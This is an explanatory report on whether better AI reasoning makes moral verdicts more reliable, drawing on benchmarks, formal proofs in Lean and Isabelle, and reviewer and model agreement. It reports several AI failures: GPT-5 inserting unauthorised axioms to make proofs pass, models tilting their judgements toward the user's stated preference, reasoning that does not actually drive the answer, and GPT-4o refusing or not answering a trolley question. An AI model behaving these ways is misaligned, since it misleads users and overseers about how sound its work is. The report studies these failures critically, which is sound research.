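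## Whether better reasoning makes moral conclusions more trustworthy

Models still make mistakes when they judge moral arguments, but these might disappear as their reasoning improves. That reasoning has improved very quickly. In November 2026, a proof made with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis, a problem about prime numbers that had been open since 1859. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong writer djbinder (2026) counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, during a wave of AI results, which was more than from 1992 to 2025 combined. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that one of Anthropic's models found, without human input, the core of an algorithm that disproves a central conjecture in computer science.

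A moral argument can be logically valid and still start from a false premise. This is the main reason to doubt that AI can settle the mere addition paradox, even if it can answer questions that defeated mathematicians for over a century.

### Where the premises come from

Mathematicians prove theorems from agreed axioms, so someone can check that each step of a proof follows without asking whether the axioms are plausible. In the mere addition paradox, people disagree about the starting points. The derivation takes only a few lines, and philosophers already know it is valid, so even unlimited skill at logic wouldn't show which of the paradox's four claims is false.

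A calculation shows how little perfect logic can add. Suppose an argument has three premises, each with an 80% chance of being true, independently of the others. Suppose there is also a 90% chance that the argument is valid. The chance that the argument is sound is then:

P(sound) = P(valid) × P(all three premises are true) = 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.46

| | Chance that the argument is valid | Chance that each premise is true | Chance that the argument is sound |
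|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.9 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.46 |
| Perfect logic | 1 | 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.51 |
| Better support for one premise | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 | 0.52 |
| Better support for all three | 0.9 | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.66 |

Removing all doubt about the logic therefore helps about as much as raising one premise from 80% to 90%.

The figures assume that the premises are independent. If they aren't, the chance that all three are true could be anywhere from 40% to 80%. The conclusion of an unsound argument may also be true for other reasons, so 0.51 is only a minimum for the probability that the conclusion is true. Logic matters more in long arguments. If an argument has twenty steps, each with a 98% chance of being correct, the chance that all of them are correct is only about 67%, and perfect logic would raise the chance of soundness from 0.34 to 0.51. But most arguments in moral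 philosophy are much shorter than mathematical proofs, and critics usually attack their premises.

### How reasoning can improve the premises

The calculation also assumes that the premises stay at 80% while the logic improves, but a better reasoner could give people reasons to change those numbers.

Better reasoning can make moral conclusions more trustworthy by exposing contradictions. If one claim implies another, the first can't be more probable than the second. Suppose someone gives average utilitarianism an 80% chance of being true, but gives what it implies about torture only a 5% chance. Once they notice the implication, they have to change at least one of those numbers. A strong reasoner could check far more cases than any philosopher has and find many such conflicts, but finding a conflict doesn't settle which number should change. Most philosophers reject average utilitarianism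 because of the torture case, but Huemer accepted the Repugnant Conclusion when he found that plausible claims implied it.

A better reasoner could also correct factual premises. Imagine a valid argument against eating fish with two moral premises and one factual premise, that fish feel pain. If each premise starts with an 80% chance of being true and research raises the factual one to 99%, the chance that the argument is sound rises from 51% to 63%. If the research shows that fish feel no pain, the argument fails, which is just as useful to know. But some disputes, such as the mere addition paradox, have no factual premise to correct.

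People often generalise too far from a few cases. Someone who judges that B is better than A+ might conclude that evening out well-being always makes an outcome better. A good reasoner would test this principle on a case in which the better-off hundred people in A+ drop from 10 to 4, the level of the other hundred. Everyone is then equal, but half of them are worse off and nobody is better off. Most people would then reject the principle, along with any argument that needs it. They could still think that B is better than A+, because B also has higher total and average well-being.

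These replies give good reasons to expect better reasoning to help somewhat. How much it helps depends on how much moral disagreement comes from such mistakes, and how much remains once people have corrected them.

### Turning reasoning mode on

The simplest test is to ask the same model the same moral questions with and without reasoning mode. *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (Madur, 2026) did this with five models and 100 scenarios, ranging from trolley cases to predictive policing. Each model gave a yes-or-no verdict and picked one of six labels for the ethical theory behind it. Madur asked every question three times in each setting and compared the majority answers. Gemini's reasoning can't be switched off completely, so Madur compared two low settings for that model.

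| Model | Average length of reasoning, in tokens | Verdict changed | Stated theory changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Claude wrote only a sentence or two of reasoning per question. Its results and GPT-5.5's are weak evidence about the effects of long reasoning. Qwen reasoned at much greater length and still changed only 9% of its verdicts.

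Madur concludes that reasoning changes the stated theory more often than the verdict. Part of the difference may arise because there are six options for the theory and only two for the verdict. Some of the changes are probably due to chance. When Madur repeated questions without changing the setting, the verdict varied on up to 7 of the 100 scenarios, and the stated theory on 4 to 22.

Reasoning might matter more in hard cases. Without it, the five models were unanimous on 79 of the 100 scenarios and disagreed on 21, which included pushing someone off a footbridge to stop a trolley, torturing a terrorist to find a bomb, and breaking harmless taboos. On these 21 scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed, close to the 5 that coin flips would produce. With reasoning mode on, the average rose to 6.7. Agreement rose on ten scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same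 on seven. Madur made about 20 comparisons in all and says this result would not survive a statistical correction for that many.

Another reason for caution is that Madur selected the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed on them without reasoning. If some of that disagreement was chance, agreement would probably have risen on a second run with or without reasoning. On the 79 unanimous scenarios, agreement could only fall, and four of them lost their unanimous verdict. Across all the scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose only from about 9.0 to 9.1. A second run without reasoning would show how much of the improvement on the 21 scenarios came from reasoning.

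Madur's results on irrelevant details are more encouraging. Ten scenarios had three versions each, which differed only in a person's race, nationality, age or a similar trait. With reasoning, the number of scenarios in which the verdict depended on the version fell from three to one for DeepSeek and from two to one for GPT-5.5 and Qwen, and no model got worse. Ten scenarios are very few, but a better reasoner should notice this kind of mistake.

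### Reasoning models still change their minds

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also tested whether reasoning models give more stable verdicts on forum posts. They used 1,200 original and rewritten posts and varied how they asked for a verdict. Four older reasoning models (o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking) changed their verdicts in 19.4% of cases. On a smaller set of unaltered posts, ordinary models had changed 22 to 28% of verdicts when the researchers moved the instructions or asked for the explanation first. The reasoning models may have been slightly more stable, but they also differed from the ordinary models in other ways.

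In about 46% of the reasoning texts, the model rechecked its conclusion or considered another interpretation. On posts where models did this under all three ways of asking, the three verdicts matched only 37.9% of the time, compared with 76.2% where they never did. The gap probably reflects harder posts rather than an effect of reconsidering, since different models tended to reconsider on the same posts. QwQ-32B may be an exception. It often wrote "but wait" and went back and forth between alternatives without settling on one, which may have made its verdicts less stable. When a model repeatedly reconsiders, another run might reach a different verdict.

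Stronger models have similar problems. *Normative Robustness as a Frontier for Non-Verifiable Reasoning in LLMs* (Tennant, Henke and colleagues, 2026) simulated 48,000 conversations about 200 dilemmas with four models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Pro, with reasoning turned on. In each conversation, the user gave at least one reason for an action and one against it. Irrelevant remarks, such as comments about the weather, made little difference. The order of the two reasons should not matter either when a judge weighs them against each other, but swapping it changed 13 to 22% of the judgements, depending on the model. Presenting the reasons in separate messages instead of one changed 10 to 24%.

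Reasoning can widen a disagreement between models and people. Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce (2026), in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap*, described two patients who needed the same kidney, one of whom had a history of heavy drinking, smoking or other unhealthy behaviour. People and models rated this patient's responsibility for the behaviour almost the same, at averages of 4.42 and 4.43 on a five-point scale. Yet most people gave the kidney to the other patient, while models usually preferred to choose at random. Reasoning mode brought most model families closer to people's judgements of responsibility but, if anything, made them more inclined to choose at random.

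"The patient is responsible for the illness" doesn't imply "the patient should have a lower chance of getting the kidney" without the further premise that responsibility for an illness should affect who gets treatment. People who accept this premise and models that reject it can disagree even if both reason correctly. More reasoning might make the missing premise easier to see, but it wouldn't show whether the premise is true.

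### The claimed shift towards utilitarianism

The psychologist Joshua Greene has argued that people who deliberate more give more utilitarian answers. In 2025, Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl reported a similar pattern in OpenAI's models. The reasoning model o1-mini was more likely than the ordinary model GPT-4o to endorse turning the trolley and pushing someone off the footbridge. If reasoning generally had this effect, utilitarians could take it as support for their theory, while critics could see it as a bias.

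Himmelreich (2026), in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, repeated the test with four models and varied the prompt. The original prompt began "You know the Trolley Problem. Should I pull the lever?" and required a yes or no answer. One variant described the case in full, and another asked whether the act was morally permissible. The table shows how often each model said yes. The first two are ordinary models and the last two are reasoning models.

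| Model | Trolley, original | Trolley, described | Trolley, "permissible" | Footbridge, original | Footbridge, described | Footbridge, "permissible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 100% | 99% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7% | 0% | 92% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 100% | 100% | 2% | 71% | 53% |
| o3 | 86% | 94% | 97% | 5% | 43% | 9% |

The result for the trolley case depended on how the prompt was worded. GPT-4o rarely said yes to the original prompt, but in 69% of its replies it refused or gave no clear answer. Himmelreich attributes this to safety training, which makes the model reluctant to advise a user to do something lethal. With the other two wordings, GPT-4o nearly always said yes, as the reasoning models did.

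The footbridge result partly held. When the prompt described the case, both reasoning models often endorsed pushing the person, and neither ordinary model did. GPT-4o-mini called the act permissible more often than any reasoning model, but this may mean little, because in the trolley case it kept answering "yes" even when Himmelreich swapped the meanings of "yes" and "no". The wordings also aren't all equivalent, since an act can be permissible without being what one should do.

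Himmelreich also found, by accident, that GPT-4o's answer to the original trolley question was yes 30% of the time on 5 March 2026 but 14% of the time nine days later, with the same prompt and model version. OpenAI may have changed the filters or other software around the model. A 16-point difference between two models tested on different days could therefore have nothing to do with reasoning.

A larger study of open models gives the claim some support. *Are Language Models Consequentialist or Deontological Moral Reasoners?* (Samway, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with their closest ordinary counterparts on 640 dilemmas in which a self-driving car with failed brakes must hit one of two groups. All six reasoning models saved the larger group more often, and five gave more consequentialist reasons. But many deontologists would also save the larger group when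 the car has to hit somebody. The largest increase in saving the larger group, from 58% to 87%, was in a small Llama model whose ordinary counterpart hardly responded to the size of the groups, so reasoning may just have helped it take size into account. Madur, who kept the model the same and changed only the reasoning setting, found no significant shift towards any theory.

### Mathematics and moral reasoning

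Being good at mathematics doesn't make a person good at moral philosophy, and the same could be true of models. *MoReBench* compared models' moral reasoning scores with their results on tests of mathematics, coding and general knowledge, and with how much users liked the models. The correlations ranged from −0.245 to 0.216, so none of these measures predicted a model's moral reasoning score. Within some model families, the smallest model had the highest score.

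These correlations are less informative than they seem. The study had only 14 models, so a measured correlation of 0.2 is compatible with a true one anywhere from about −0.4 to 0.7. The scores also came from the text that models wrote before answering, and longer texts met more of the criteria. After a correction for length, the largest model scored highest in four of the five families. Gemini 2.5 Pro integrated competing considerations as the experts wanted in only 26.9% of cases, although its developer was known for its results in mathematics and coding competitions. But Google publishes only summaries of the model's reasoning, which may explain the low score. When Zhu and Lazar scored answers instead, Gemini 2.5 Pro did slightly better than Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.

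Scores on the Conceptual Reasoning Index have risen steadily since late 2024, according to Cooper and colleagues. Over the same period, models became much better at mathematics and coding. This suggests that general progress helps with philosophical arguments too, although the correlation is imperfect. Claude Fable 5, for example, was Anthropic's best model on many other tests in August 2026, but not on this one.

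### Calculating correctly and choosing a theory

DTBench, one part of the index, tests models on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally, using cases like Newcomb's problem. Epoch AI explains that 407 of its questions have objectively correct answers, while another 130 ask about a model's attitudes, such as which choice it recommends. The attitude questions don't count towards the score because they have no agreed answers.

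Newcomb's problem shows the difference. Suppose one box contains $1,000, and a second contains $1,000,000 if a predictor expected you to take only that box, and nothing otherwise. The predictor is right 99% of the time. Evidential decision theory tells you to treat your choice as evidence about the prediction:

- Taking only the second box is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average.
- Taking both is worth 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000 on average.

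So this theory recommends taking one box. Causal decision theory instead considers only what your choice can cause. The predictor has already filled the boxes, so your choice can't change p, the chance that the million is there. Taking one box is worth p × $1,000,000, and taking both is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000, which is $1,000 more whatever p is.

A model can correctly calculate what each of the two theories recommends, but the calculations don't show which theory to follow. On the questions that have correct answers, Claude Fable 5 scored 98%, where guessing would get 40%. Models might soon make almost no technical mistakes in decision theory while its central dispute is still open. More capable models tend to favour evidential decision theory in the attitude questions. They may have found a consideration that earlier models missed, or training may have given them the preference.

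The same is true in population ethics. A model can correctly calculate how total utilitarianism and a critical-level theory rank populations A and B. To judge which population is better, it would still have to choose between the theories.

### Whether the written reasons produce the verdict

A model in reasoning mode might reach its verdict in some way other than the reasoning it shows, and write that reasoning to fit, as people often do. This matters to a reader who wants to rely on the verdict, though not to one who only wants to assess the argument, since an argument's soundness doesn't depend on what led someone to write it. If the model could have defended the opposite verdict equally well, the length and quality of its reasoning are no evidence that it chose the right one.

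*Lie to Me* (2026) reviews ways to test whether a model's written reasoning produced its answer, on questions in general. Researchers have cut the reasoning short, inserted mistakes or reworded it, and checked whether the answer changed. If the answer stays the same whatever happens to the reasoning, the reasoning probably didn't produce it. Others have added a hint to the question to see whether the model's reasoning reveals the hint's influence. In one such study, reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but the study used only hints about the user's opinion. Another study found that written reasoning is also often unfaithful in ordinary use.

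Samway and colleagues came closer to testing this for moral questions by having models give their reasons either before or after deciding. Writing out the reasons first affected the choice, as models then saved the larger group 79% of the time, compared with 64% when they decided first.

Models also gave more deontological reasons before a decision than after it, even though they saved more lives when they reasoned first. Part of the explanation is that Samway and colleagues counted an appeal to the equal worth of every life as deontological, and models that often made this appeal also tended to save the larger group. Reasons given before a decision predicted the choices better than later explanations did, but this was a comparison between models and doesn't show that a particular reason led to a particular choice.

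*Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studied models that sometimes act against their own moral judgement. Before acting, the models either thought about what was at stake or did an unrelated task of the same length, to control for any effect of writing something first. Their actions matched their judgement more closely when they had thought about the stakes. For OLMo 3, one of the two models, simply naming the relevant moral norm accounted for about a third of the effect, although the true share could be anywhere from 18 to 64%. The content of the reasoning therefore mattered, but a good part of its effect may have come from a reminder of the norm rather than from working through an argument.

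Other studies looked for mismatches between reasons and choices. *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* (Kasat, Singh and colleagues, 2026) collected over 600 responses from 13 models to six classic dilemmas. Another model sorted the reasons into the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's stages of moral development, which run from avoiding punishment to following universal principles. It placed 86% of the responses in the two highest stages, compared with only about 20% of human reasoning. Some models gave high-stage reasons for choices that seemed to belong to a lower stage. This mismatch was smallest in large reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1. The mismatch is only weak evidence that the stated reasons didn't guide the choices, because Kohlberg's stages describe how people justify a choice, and people at the same stage can choose differently.

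More worryingly, Tennant and colleagues found that when the simulated user said which action they favoured, the models' judgements moved towards it, by up to 6.5% on average, and so did their justifications. Someone who read only one of these conversations might find nothing wrong with the argument, because the problem is visible only in comparison with a conversation in which the user favoured the other side.

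### Switching theories along the way

Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, examined whether a model sticks to one ethical theory within a single chain of reasoning. GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B each answered about 1,200 questions in four steps: identifying the issue, considering intentions and context, evaluating the situation from multiple perspectives, and reaching a judgement. For each step, another model divided 100 points among five ethical theories. The theory with the most points changed from one step to the next 55 to 58% of the time, and only 16 to 18% of the chains kept the same leading theory throughout.

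The prompt probably encouraged some of this switching, since it set the four steps and asked for several perspectives in the third. All three models leaned most towards utilitarianism at that step. The leading theory typically received only about 35 of the 100 points, so a "switch" could be a small change of emphasis. Human reviewers judged 94% of the switches they examined to be logically justified.

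Switching between theories may even be useful. In a separate experiment with six OpenAI models, the four-step format raised agreement with the benchmark's answers from 53.8% to 60.8% when models could draw on any theory. When they had to use a single theory with the same format, agreement was only 53.4%, but this figure is an average over five assigned theories, including some that models rarely use unprompted. The benchmark's answers are also mostly common moral judgements about everyday situations. A faithful utilitarian or Kantian would sometimes disagree with them, so a higher score doesn't show that mixing theories leads to better moral conclusions.

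Judgements from chains that switched theories were also easier to overturn. Huang and colleagues challenged 40 chains with persuasive attacks, such as appeals to authority or a new emphasis on consequences. Models reported changing their judgement in 88% of trials after a switching chain, compared with 68% after a consistent one.

A philosopher can reasonably appeal to well-being, fairness and duty in the same argument, as long as the resulting claims can all be true. A model working through the mere addition paradox could accept claim 1 because the extra people harm nobody, and claim 2 because B has more well-being and less inequality. It could accept claim 3 because it looks like part of the meaning of "better", and claim 4 because life in A is much richer. Each step would be sensible, but the four claims can't all be true.

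## Checking moral reasoning independently of the model

A model that endorses all four of Parfit's claims has contradicted itself, and anyone can confirm this with a few lines of formal proof, without relying on a model. Checking other aspects of a moral argument, such as whether its premises are plausible, depends more on people's judgement or on other models.

### Entering the paradox in a proof assistant

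A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean or Isabelle, that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. A small core of the program does the final checking, so it makes no difference whether a professor or a language model wrote the proof. Somebody first has to translate the argument from English, which is called formalisation. In Lean, the mere addition paradox looks like this:

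```
theorem mere_addition (Pop : Type) (A Aplus B : Pop)
    (atLeast : Pop → Pop → Prop)
    (h1 : atLeast Aplus A)
    (h2 : atLeast B Aplus ∧ ¬ atLeast Aplus B)
    (h3 : ∀ x y z, atLeast x y → atLeast y z → atLeast x z)
    (h4 : atLeast A B ∧ ¬ atLeast B A) : False :=
  h4.2 (h3 B Aplus A h2.1 h1)
```

The first line introduces three populations, and the second introduces a relation, where "atLeast x y" means that x is at least as good as y. Lines h1 to h4 state the four claims, with ∧ for "and", ¬ for "not" and ∀ for "for all". Lines h2 and h4 express "better than" using "atLeast". "False" means that the theorem derives a contradiction.

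The whole proof is in the last line, which applies transitivity to B, A+ and A to conclude that B is at least as good as A. This contradicts the second half of claim 4. The proof doesn't use the other half of claim 4, or the part of claim 2 that makes B strictly better than A+, so someone who thinks B and A+ are equally good still faces the contradiction.

Lean guarantees that h1 to h4 can't all be true as written, but it doesn't show which of them is false. With small changes, the same proof shows that h2, h3 and h4 refute h1, or that h1, h2 and h3 refute h4, and Lean would accept either version.

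Even with the numbers added, the user has to choose a definition of "at least as good as", and that choice determines which claim Lean can disprove. If the user defines it by total well-being, Lean can prove claims 1 to 3 and disprove claim 4. If the user defines it by average well-being, or by a critical level of 7, Lean can prove claims 2 to 4 and disprove claim 1.

Lean also can't check whether the formal text is about population ethics. If A, A+ and B were three people and "atLeast" meant "is at least as tall as", the same proof would show that A+ can't be at least as tall as A while B is taller than A+ and A is taller than B. A reader has to compare the formal text with the original argument to judge whether the translation is faithful.

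Small differences in translation can change what follows from the premises. If h1 used Parfit's own wording, that A+ is not worse than A, claims 1 to 3 would no longer imply that B is at least as good as A. Someone who wrote "at least as good as" in h1 without noticing the difference would have a machine-checked proof of a conclusion that Parfit's premises don't support.

### Searching for a way out

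Proof assistants can also help philosophers look for ways to avoid a paradox. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, entered claims 1, 2 and 4 in Isabelle and tested them with and without transitivity. With transitivity, a proof-search tool found the contradiction. Without it, a tool that searches for examples found a ranking in which all three claims hold. The ranking is circular, with B beating A+, A+ tying with A, and A beating B.

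Dropping transitivity altogether is drastic, so Parent and Benzmüller also tried weaker versions. One is acyclicity, which forbids circles in which every step is strictly better than the last. Another is quasi-transitivity, which requires "better than", but not "equally good", to be transitive. Using Isabelle, they found that the three claims are consistent with either.

Neither result resolves the problem as easily as it may seem to. The circle above satisfies acyclicity because one of its steps is a tie. But someone with this ranking would pay to swap A+ for B, pay again to swap B for A, and might then swap A for the equally good A+. They would be back where they started with less money, so a version of the money pump still works.

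Quasi-transitivity doesn't remove the contradiction if each population is a single outcome. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then A is better than A+, which contradicts claim 1. The claims are consistent in Isabelle only because the formalisation treats "A" as a description that several possible worlds can fit, and compares populations by the best worlds that fit each description. Isabelle's example has four worlds for three populations. Parfit's description of the populations leaves little room for such variation.

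The results also depended on the definition of "best". A world could count as best if it is at least as good as every alternative, or if no alternative is better. The two definitions differ when some worlds are incomparable. Under the second, the three claims are consistent with full transitivity if there is an endless chain of better and better worlds. Parent and Benzmüller consider this solution questionable. A user who learned only that Isabelle had found the claims consistent would miss these conditions, so the formalisation needs as much scrutiny as the result.

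### Gödel's and Gewirth's arguments

An automatic prover has found a mistake that philosophers had missed for decades. The logician Kurt Gödel left an argument that a being with every "positive" property must exist, and the manuscript has circulated since the early 1970s. Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo report in *The Inconsistency in Gödel's Ontological Argument* that the prover Leo-II found in 2013 that Gödel's axioms contradict each other. Anything follows from contradictory axioms, including that no such being exists. The two researchers needed a long time to understand the prover's output, which they then reconstructed in Isabelle.

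Benzmüller, Weber and Woltzenlogel Paleo also discuss the cause, which was an omission in a definition. Gödel defined a thing's essence as a property that implies all its other properties, but left out the condition that the thing must have the property. A property that nothing could have implies every property, so by this definition it is an essence of everything. Gödel also held that a thing exists necessarily only if something must have each of its essences. It follows that nothing could exist necessarily, but his other axioms imply that something could. The logician Dana Scott's version of the argument includes the missing condition, and a check in Isabelle confirmed that this version is valid.

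Philosophers still disagree about Gödel's argument, partly because the same words can be formalised in different ways. Scott's version implies that whatever is true is necessarily true, which most people find hard to believe. Odifreddi and Gomes argued that any theory with a certain structure of positive properties, and with God as its source, has this implication. Benzmüller (2026), in *Demodalising Gödel's God?*, answered with a counterexample, using Claude to help prepare the machine-checked proofs. The counterexample has one individual and two possible worlds, and the positive properties in each world are those the individual has there. Something can be true in one world and false in the other, so not everything true is necessary.

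The counterexample works only if positive properties can differ between worlds. Benzmüller proved that ruling out such differences is exactly what restores the implication, and noted that the two sides disagree about whether the structure should rule them out. Isabelle can check what follows from each reading, but not which reading is right.

A moral argument by the American philosopher Alan Gewirth raises the same problem. Gewirth tried to show that anyone who acts for a purpose must accept, on pain of contradiction, that every agent has a right to freedom and well-being. In outline, the argument runs:

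1. I act for a purpose, so I regard that purpose as good.
2. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose.
3. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods for me.
4. So I have a right to them.
5. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

In *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) rebuilt Gewirth's argument in Isabelle and proved it valid, but only after adding premises that Gewirth had not stated. They also replaced the principle that "ought" implies "can" with the principle that if something ought to happen, it ought to be possible. Using Isabelle, they found an example in which all the premises hold, so the premises don't contradict each other as Gödel's axioms did.

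One added premise is that if something is possible and necessarily good from an agent's point of view, it ought to happen. The argument relies heavily on this premise to get from step 3 to step 4. A critic can deny it, because something may be good for me without anyone else having a duty to let me have it. Another added premise is that someone is interfering with a state of affairs exactly when that state of affairs is impossible. Taken literally, this implies that if an illness makes someone's well-being impossible, somebody must be interfering with it. A critic could weaken the premise to avoid this implication, and Isabelle could help check whether the conclusion still follows.

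Beyleveld (2011), in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights*, says that Gewirth's claim has met widespread scepticism. The formal proof gives sceptics a precise list of premises to dispute, but it doesn't prove the sceptics wrong. The same is true of *Automated Kantian Ethics* (2022), which uses Isabelle to prove that lying is wrong on a Kantian theory. The proof relies on a definition of lying and an assumption about the convention of trust, so someone who rejects either can reject the conclusion.

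### Impossibility theorems in population ethics

The mere addition paradox is the simplest of a family of results. Gustaf Arrhenius proved several impossibility theorems, each meant to show that no theory of population ethics can satisfy a short list of plausible conditions. These theorems are harder to check by eye than Parfit's paradox. Thomas's *Reconstructing Arrhenius's Impossibility Theorems* gives shorter proofs and corrects an apparent problem in the sixth theorem, the one Arrhenius favoured.

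A correct proof can still depend on an assumption that readers may want to reject. Thornley explains in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Prospect Axiology (Independently of Finite Fine-Grainedness)* that each of Arrhenius's theorems assumes that a finite number of small steps can lead from any level of well-being to any other. Someone who denies this can hold that no number of barely happy lives is as good as one excellent life, and still satisfy all the plausible conditions in the theorems. A formal version of the proofs would list the assumption next to the moral conditions, where readers who want to avoid the conclusion would easily see it.

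Formalisation has already exposed gaps in proofs in social choice theory, a neighbouring field. Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's rankings of options into a group ranking can satisfy a few reasonable conditions at once. *Social Choice Theory in HOL* describes Isabelle proofs of this theorem. Its author could not formalise one published proof until a revised version appeared in 2005, and found that various versions of the proof omitted cases. The theorem was correct, but people checking the proofs on paper had missed the gaps.

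### When AI does the translation

Philosophers have formalised few moral arguments, partly because the work used to be slow, but AI is making it faster. *Do LLMs Game Formalization?* (Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut, 2026) reports that earlier models such as GPT-4 produced a successful proof only 10 to 15% of the time when they had to translate a problem and prove the result in one go. Newer models do this well enough for the approach to be practical.

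Translation is likely to be harder to check in ethics than in mathematics, because mathematicians have large libraries of agreed definitions, while someone formalising a moral argument often has to invent the terms. Kim and colleagues tested GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 on 303 short logic problems in English, where the models also had to write the axioms from scratch. When a model wrote the translation and the proof together, Lean accepted 87 to 99% of its output, and the researchers found no systematic cheating. The models usually reported failure when they couldn't find a proof.

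The researchers also split the task into two stages and told the model not to change its translation while looking for a proof. GPT-5 added axioms anyway in 107 of 909 runs. In over half of the cases the researchers classified, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Comparing the two stages easily catches this. DeepSeek-R1 instead tended to mistranslate premises in the first stage, which the comparison can't reveal. It once translated "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores, and the AI model the researchers used to check translations did not flag the mistake.

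A model may also make a bad argument look valid by correcting it during translation. Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) tested this in *FaithformBench* by changing correct steps in mathematical reasoning into incorrect ones and having eight systems translate both versions into Lean. They made one step that used the equation 3ˣ = 5 invalid by changing a number elsewhere in the step. Kimina, a specialised system, had correctly treated x as a real number in the original, but it declared x to be a natural number in the altered version. No natural number solves the equation, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could prove the false conclusion.

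All four specialised systems often turned incorrect steps into provable statements, and those that were better at translating correct steps did this more often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it significantly less often. Cornish and colleagues tested only mathematics, but a similar mistake could occur in population ethics. If an author wrongly treated "not worse than" as transitive, a system that translated it as "at least as good as" would remove the error, and the user would wrongly conclude that the original argument was valid.

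Translating an argument into formal logic can create false contradictions as well as hide real mistakes. Nokhiz and colleagues translated models' moral answers into modal logic and then looked for contradictions between them, so a mistranslation could have produced a false contradiction. A useful safeguard is to have someone who hasn't seen the original translate the formal version back into English, then compare the result with the original.

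### Blind review by experts

Once an argument's logic is found to be sound, someone still has to judge its premises. Experts can do this in a blind review, without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the argument. This keeps them from marking it down because a machine wrote it or up because a famous colleague did. They can also judge whether the argument states opposing views fairly, answers the best objections and is as good as philosophers' work on the same problem.

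The organiser can test the reviewers by including arguments with known mistakes, such as an unnoticed switch between "not worse than" and "at least as good as". Suppose each reviewer finds 60% of these mistakes. If three reviewers read each argument and their oversights are independent, all three will miss a given mistake 0.4³ ≈ 6% of the time. If all three miss the same mistakes far more often than that, they probably share a blind spot, and adding another reviewer with the same background won't help much.

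Disagreement among experts limits what a review can establish. The raters for LMCA, for example, could not resolve every disagreement by discussion. A small panel may also leave out a major theory. In the PhilPapers Survey, 30.6% of respondents favoured consequentialism, so a panel of three respondents picked at random would have about a one-in-three chance (0.694³) of including no consequentialists.

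Such a panel might accept claim 4 too easily, so it is better to choose reviewers who hold different theories. The organiser can also ask them to grade the argument separately from its conclusion. A utilitarian's judgement that an argument for utilitarianism fails is more informative than the same judgement from a critic, because the utilitarian would have liked the argument to succeed. A premise that reviewers from every camp accept could still be false, since they might all share the same mistaken intuition.

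Fluent prose can make a weak argument look better, and hiding the author's name doesn't prevent this. Rewriting every argument as a list of numbered premises would help, although whoever does the rewriting may fix flaws in the argument without noticing. Reviewers should also be able to send objections and assess the replies, because a model that writes a good answer may still defend it badly, as one participant in the study by Meng and colleagues found.

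### Agreement between models

Asking several models is cheaper than recruiting experts, and agreement between them can look like strong evidence. Suppose five judges answer a yes-or-no question, and each is right 70% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is right whenever at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 84%

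If all five judges copy one judge half the time, the majority is right in those cases only as often as that judge is, which is 70% of the time. Its overall accuracy then falls from 84% to 0.5 × 84% + 0.5 × 70% = 77%. Copying reduces the value of a unanimous verdict even more.

| | Always independent | All copy one judge half the time |
|---|---|---|
| The majority is right | 84% | 77% |
| All five agree | 17% | 59% |
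| They are right when all five agree | 99% | 74% |

Independent judges rarely all agree, but when they do, they are almost always right. Judges who often copy one another agree much more often, but their unanimous verdict is hardly more reliable than a single judge's. A user who sees five models agree can't tell from their answers whether the models reached them independently.

Different models can make the same mistakes because they learn from many of the same books, papers and websites, and some also learn from text that other models wrote. If most of this text presents Parfit's Z as obviously worse than A, models from five companies may all favour claim 4 for that reason. The five models in Madur's study agreed on most scenarios, but this doesn't show how much of the agreement came from shared sources and how much from easy questions.

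Researchers can estimate how far models' errors overlap by testing them on questions with known answers, such as whether an argument is valid. Two judges that were each wrong on 30% of the questions would both be wrong on 9% if their errors were independent, and on 19.5% with the copying described above. The overlap could be larger on moral questions, because there is no answer key for correcting the models' shared leanings during training.

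The calculation also depends on each judge being right more often than not. If each were right only 40% of the time, a majority of five independent judges would be right just 32% of the time, so consulting more models would make the verdict less reliable. The models' accuracy could fall below 50% if they share a mistaken intuition about large numbers, as Huemer would suspect for claim 4, and nobody can measure their accuracy on that claim to find out.

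More fundamentally, the calculation assumes that a correct answer exists. If only a reasoner's habits determine which of Parfit's claims to give up, "right 70% of the time" has no meaning, and agreement shows only that the models have similar habits. Asking several models whether an argument is valid, or what the strongest objections to it are, is therefore more useful, because a user can check the answers. The most valuable objection may be one that only one of the five models raises.

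### Looking inside the model

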